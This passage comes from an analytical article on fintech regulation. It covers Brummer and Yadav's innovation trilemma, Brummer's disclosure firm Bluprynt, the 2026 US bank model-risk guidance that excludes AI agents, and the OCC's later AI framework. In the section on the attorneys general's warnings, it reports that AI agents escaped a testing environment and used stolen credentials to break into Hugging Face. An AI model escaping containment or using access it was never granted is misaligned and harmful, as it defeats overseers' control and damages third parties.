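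Brummer and Yadav also call for international standards, because digital services cross borders easily. After 2008, the United States and the European Union required firms to report derivatives trades but chose different data fields, so supervisors struggled to combine the reports. Brummer and Yadav would build on existing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies. These bodies issue nonbinding standards that countries adopt in their own laws, a process Brummer had studied in earlier books.

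Countries may find even modest cooperation difficult. Malaysia and Singapore, for instance, designed their sandboxes mainly to benefit their home markets. In 2020 an international network of regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Allen reports that 38 firms applied, nine passed the assessment and only two reached live testing, and the network has not run another round. The proposal also does not address the risk that lenders' errors may become more alike if every country approves the same modelling methods.

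Finally, Brummer and Yadav want firms to monitor one another, write codes of conduct, and punish offenders by damaging their reputations or excluding them from the market. Firms often understand new technology better than regulators do. For example, Canadian authorities worked with R3, a group of about 80 financial firms, to study whether banks should settle payments on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions. They decided that the technology was not ready. This example shows that firms can inform regulators, but it doesn't show that they will discipline one another.

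Brummer and Yadav recognise that self-regulation failed in the market for credit default swaps before 2008, and they want industry codes only to supplement public supervision. Their proposal is also hard to reconcile with their earlier point that no firm in a long supply chain has much reason to monitor all of it. A lender that discovered a fault in a shared credit model might even prefer to sell its loans before warning anyone.

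### Criticism of the trilemma

Brummer and Yadav offer no way to measure the three goals, so it is hard to tell when a regulator has achieved one. They also treat clear rules and simple rules as the same thing. An instruction to "treat customers fairly" is simple but vague, while a long table of capital requirements can be complicated but clear. The goals can also support one another. Brummer and Yadav themselves note that new technology can help detect fraud and that simple rules make it easier for new firms to compete.

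The claim also becomes weaker as the article goes on. At first it is that regulators can achieve only two of the three goals. Later it is that they can "fully achieve" only two and can use the four methods to reduce the conflict. The weaker version is more believable but harder to disprove, because almost any policy falls short of some goal. Economists have a better-known trilemma, in which a country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and an independent interest rate. It follows from a specific mechanism: investors move their money to wherever interest rates are higher until the country can no longer keep its exchange rate fixed. The innovation trilemma has no comparable mechanism that would make it impossible to achieve all three goals.

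Direct published criticism is scarce. Universität Hamburg (2021) summarised the article without raising objections, and Jackson calls the trilemma "insightful" in a footnote. He suggests another reason why clear rules and market integrity may conflict. If regulators draw a precise line around the activities they supervise, firms can arrange contracts that keep them just outside it. A vague line is harder to evade, but it discourages innovation and raises compliance costs.

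Awrey, Macey and Zhang (2022), in *Fintech and the Payments Trilemma*, describe trade-offs among a different set of three goals: stability, access to payment networks and investment in them. Clear rules are not included. This difference suggests that the number three reflects Brummer and Yadav's choice of goals more than a fixed limit on regulation. It does not refute their argument, since they say that regulators have many objectives and that they selected the three most relevant to fintech.

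A more basic objection is that innovation should not be a goal at all. Allen argues in *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism* (2025) that Silicon Valley's style of innovation is poorly suited to complex problems such as financial inclusion, which Brummer and Yadav count among fintech's possible benefits. If innovation is valuable only when it helps the public, a regulator loses nothing of value by banning a useless product. The conflict remains for products that would help people, and regulators often cannot tell which those are until people have used them.

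## 2020 to 2026: AI agents, automated compliance and the regulators' choices

After 2019 Brummer turned mainly to crypto assets, digital tokens that people hold and trade on blockchains. He does not appear to have written a sequel to his article with Yadav, and his known remarks about AI since then are few and brief. His company, Bluprynt, works on the related problem of putting legal disclosures into a form that software can use. Meanwhile, US bank regulators had to decide how to supervise generative AI, which produces text and other content, and AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

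### What Brummer has said about AI

On January 7, 2025, Brummer released an episode of his podcast, *Fintech Beat*, about AI agents in crypto. It is the only one of the fourteen episodes released between late August 2023 and February 2025 with AI in its title or summary. His guest, the lawyer Lewis Cohen, was announced as explaining why such agents should surprise nobody and how regulators should respond. The episode shows that the subject interested Brummer, but the announcement doesn't give his own views on it.

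Brummer gives his own views in an interview for *The Architects*, a podcast series on the US financial system from Flourish Ventures and This Week in Fintech. The interview appears to date from the second half of 2025, because an advertisement in the recording gives the year and Brummer mentions the new federal law on stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar), which President Trump signed that July.

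The episode is about generative AI in compliance, but most of the detail comes from the other guest, Snigda Kumar, whose company Brico automates state licensing. She says AI is good at reading thousands of rules and matching them to a company's data, but still weak at carrying out tasks for people. The transcript attributes to Brummer a joke about having ChatGPT reduce regulators' documents to five bullet points, but the replies suggest that Kabir Kumar, an investor who co-hosted the episode, made it. Brummer had just said that his own team reads the documents.

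Brummer gave only one substantial answer that touched on AI. Nik Milanovic, the other host, had asked whether regulators could write rules for technologies such as generative AI and stablecoins before a large loss forced them to. Brummer replied that new technologies always carry "unknown unknowns" and that it could take 20 years to learn whether one is any good. He suggested that regulators let firms experiment with ways of complying as well as with products. If a new compliance tool fell short where the law was unclear, the regulator could recognise that the firm had been trying to comply.

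This extends his 2015 case for pilot programs, but it does not deal with correlated failure. A regulator can learn from one firm's faulty compliance tool with little harm done, but if a hundred firms have bought the same tool, they may all break the same rule at once.

Milanovic then suggested that AI might analyse blockchain records to give regulators a current picture of lending and payments, so that they could spot a weak credit market early. Brummer talked about what regulators can learn from experiments in other states and countries, and why they hesitate to act, but did not address the role of AI. "Regulators never get credit when things go well," he said, and they always get the blame when things go badly. He also complained that some sandboxes are too demanding for firms and almost impossible to leave for the open market. In 2019 he and Yadav had worried more about how little regulators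 could learn from sandboxes.

### Rules as a means of growth

Brummer describes securities law as a "communication channel" that determines what companies must tell investors and how fully. He also calls compliance "the architecture through which a company scales", because a young firm that complies with the rules can grow faster and with fewer problems.

He therefore rejects the idea that the United States is deregulating, at least in crypto. "I wouldn't call it deregulation," he says. Agencies were about to write detailed rules under the stablecoin law, and Congress was debating another law on crypto markets. Earlier that year, in *The SEC Has Logged On*, Reinsch and Brummer (2025) praised the SEC staff for issuing guidance on April 10 about what crypto companies should disclose, after years in which the agency had relied on enforcement cases.

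Brummer is right that crypto firms face more written rules, but the amount of text is a poor measure of strictness. The SEC's later proposal for crypto assets is 402 pages long and includes two exemptions for new projects, according to Blockworks' *Disclosure is all you need*.

His optimism about rules is also in tension with the innovation trilemma, in which clear rules and innovation come at the expense of market integrity. In the interview, he says clear rules both help firms grow and protect the market. Cheaper compliance might reconcile the two positions. If software made complicated rules easy to follow, regulators could protect the market without driving out small firms. Bluprynt sells cheaper compliance, but Brummer does not make this argument in terms of the trilemma.

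### How Bluprynt turns disclosures into data

Brummer launched Bluprynt in May 2024 with backing from the trading app Robinhood and a former head of PayPal (Hamilton, 2024, *Leading Crypto-Policy Academic in Washington to Open Disclosure Firm Bluprynt*). A company that issues a token usually describes it in a long document. Bluprynt helps the company prepare this document, in a process Brummer compares to the tax program TurboTax, and then packages the information as data that other programs can use.

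An issuer might disclose on page 30 of a document that it can freeze any customer's tokens. In machine-readable form, the same fact might appear in a labelled field, "issuer can freeze tokens: yes", which a bank's software could check for a thousand tokens in seconds. Brummer also wants the content of disclosures to change. Existing forms cover a company's board, for example, but not who controls the nodes, the computers that keep a blockchain running.

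The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets regulation already requires token issuers to publish disclosures that software can read. The Block's *Crypto disclosure firm Bluprynt releases standards to help token issuers comply* (2024) reports that Brummer founded Bluprynt partly to make such rules easier to follow.

In 2025 Bluprynt introduced "know your issuer", a service that links a token to information about its issuer that software can check. The name echoes the "know your customer" checks that banks must make. Anyone can create a token and give it the name of a well-known stablecoin, so a bank needs to know who issued a token before holding it. According to Pulse 2.0's *Bluprynt*, the company tested the service with the stablecoin issuers Paxos and Circle.

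Brummer has a direct commercial interest in these ideas as the founder and chief executive of Bluprynt, which has raised $4.25 million in early funding. New disclosure rules, or more tolerance for experiments in compliance, would probably bring the company business. Flourish Ventures, which co-produced the interview, is also an investor and explains its decision in *Why We Invested in Bluprynt*. Brummer sits on the board of PayPal Digital, according to a CoinDesk biography, and Paxos issues PayPal's stablecoin. His case for better disclosure may still be sound, and he had called for experiments long before he founded Bluprynt.

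### Identifying an issuer and understanding a model

Machine-readable disclosure alone would do little to reduce the opacity that Brummer and Yadav described in 2019. A lender could truthfully disclose who built its credit model, what data the model uses and when it last changed, and an examiner would still not know which loans the model would approve in a recession. "Know your issuer" addresses an easier problem, because someone can check who issued a token.

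The same technique could help more with correlated failure, although Bluprynt does not appear to offer it for that. If every lender had to report its model's supplier and defaults in one format, a supervisor's software could pool the records of lenders that share a model. The hard part would be political, because regulators would have to agree on the fields and require lenders to fill them in.

Standardised data can also spread mistakes. If banks' programs automatically accept any token whose data marks the issuer as genuine, a false entry could lead all of them to accept a fake token before anyone checks. Brummer calls his company, Bluprynt, "base layer infrastructure" on which others can build. If many institutions do build on it, a fault or break-in there could affect many of them at once.

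### The bank guidance of April 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that banks test models, compare predictions with results and have independent experts challenge the developers. It also recommends that banks consider their models together, because several may rely on the same assumptions, data or methods.

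A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to use their existing risk management to choose controls for these systems. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about AI models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models.

The agencies say their principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include most of the self-adjusting credit models that worried Brummer and Yadav. *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance*, published in RealClearMarkets, therefore overstates the omission when it objects that regulators had "carved AI out" just as banks were building it into lending and trading. The guidance is not binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but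 they can act against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models.

The gap matters most where an agent and an ordinary model work together. An agent might read a loan applicant's documents, pass the figures to a credit model and issue the loan. If it mistakes a monthly income of $3,000 for a weekly one, the credit model will assess the applicant as if they earned $13,000 a month. The bank could then make a bad loan even if it had tested the credit model thoroughly under the guidance, because the error came from the agent.

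### The omission and the trilemma

Brummer does not appear to have applied the trilemma to the April guidance, so this analysis is not his. The agencies could have applied their existing principles to agents without exceptions, which would have been simple and protective. But a bank may be unable to validate an agent built on another company's language model, especially if the supplier keeps changing it, so some banks would have had to keep agents out of important work. Separate requirements for lending, payments and customer service would have left more room for innovation, but the rulebook would have been long and soon out of date. The agencies instead excluded agents, keeping the guidance short and leaving banks free to experiment but accepting a greater risk to market integrity.

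Leaving AI agents out of the guidance keeps it simple but does not make it clear. A bank knows that the guidance does not cover its agents, but it does not know which controls an examiner will accept instead. The trilemma treats simplicity and clarity as one goal, so it does not account for this uncertainty.

It also cannot show why the agencies made these choices. They explained that the technology was changing quickly, which is a good reason to wait if they expect to learn more soon. Brummer's remark about blame suggests another motive, since an agency that endorses a method of control may be blamed if the method fails.

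### Warnings and a new framework

State officials wanted faster action. Twenty-six state and territorial attorneys general wrote to the leaders of Congress on September 23, 2026, that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system" (Connecticut Daily Intel, *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI*, 2026). Their main example was from July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Their demands include federal oversight of safety testing, government-led responses to incidents and a guarantee that federal law will not override state laws (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework*, 2026).

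The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can break into other companies' computers, but it did not involve lending or trading. The warning about finance is therefore a prediction, and it is strongest for cyberattacks. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a person in China had probably used AI tools to hack South Korean banks. They also found that three US regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems.

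Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, presents the attorneys general as taking the opposite approach to the federal banking agencies. The agencies' April guidance is for banks, while the attorneys general use their letter to ask Congress to regulate AI developers, over whom financial supervisors have no authority.

Brummer's view of federalism partly supports the attorneys general on state laws. In the 2025 interview he described a "conveyor belt of policy", in which states try different approaches and a national rule follows once they approach consensus. He was discussing financial rules, but the same reasoning would count against overriding state AI laws while officials still disagree about what works.

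In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued instead that examiners already had usable tools. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that state bank regulators had just published questions and risk tiers for their own examiners. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, most of them far smaller than the banks the April guidance was written for.

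The OCC partly filled the federal gap on November 4, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examiners. The framework (OCC 2026) uses "super intelligence" as its new name for AI, following an executive order. It applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and has sixteen components, from permitted uses to recovery after a failure. It bases the strength of controls on the harm a system could do, so a simple agent that can make payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this test, the agent that issues loans would deserve close attention even if its technology were basic.

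In trilemma terms, the OCC accepted more complexity to leave room for both innovation and market integrity. But *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. Any gain in market integrity will depend on what examiners ask and how banks respond.

The framework also addresses shared errors less strongly than the April guidance does. In April the agencies advised banks to assess their models' risks in aggregate, but in November the OCC said that its framework implied no requirement to aggregate AI risk. A bank could therefore assess its lending, payments and fraud agents separately and overlook that they all run on the same supplier's model. Even the April advice covers only the models within one bank, not a model that twenty banks share. Both documents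 also deal with banks' own systems, whereas the faster bank runs that Barr fears could come from customers' agents.
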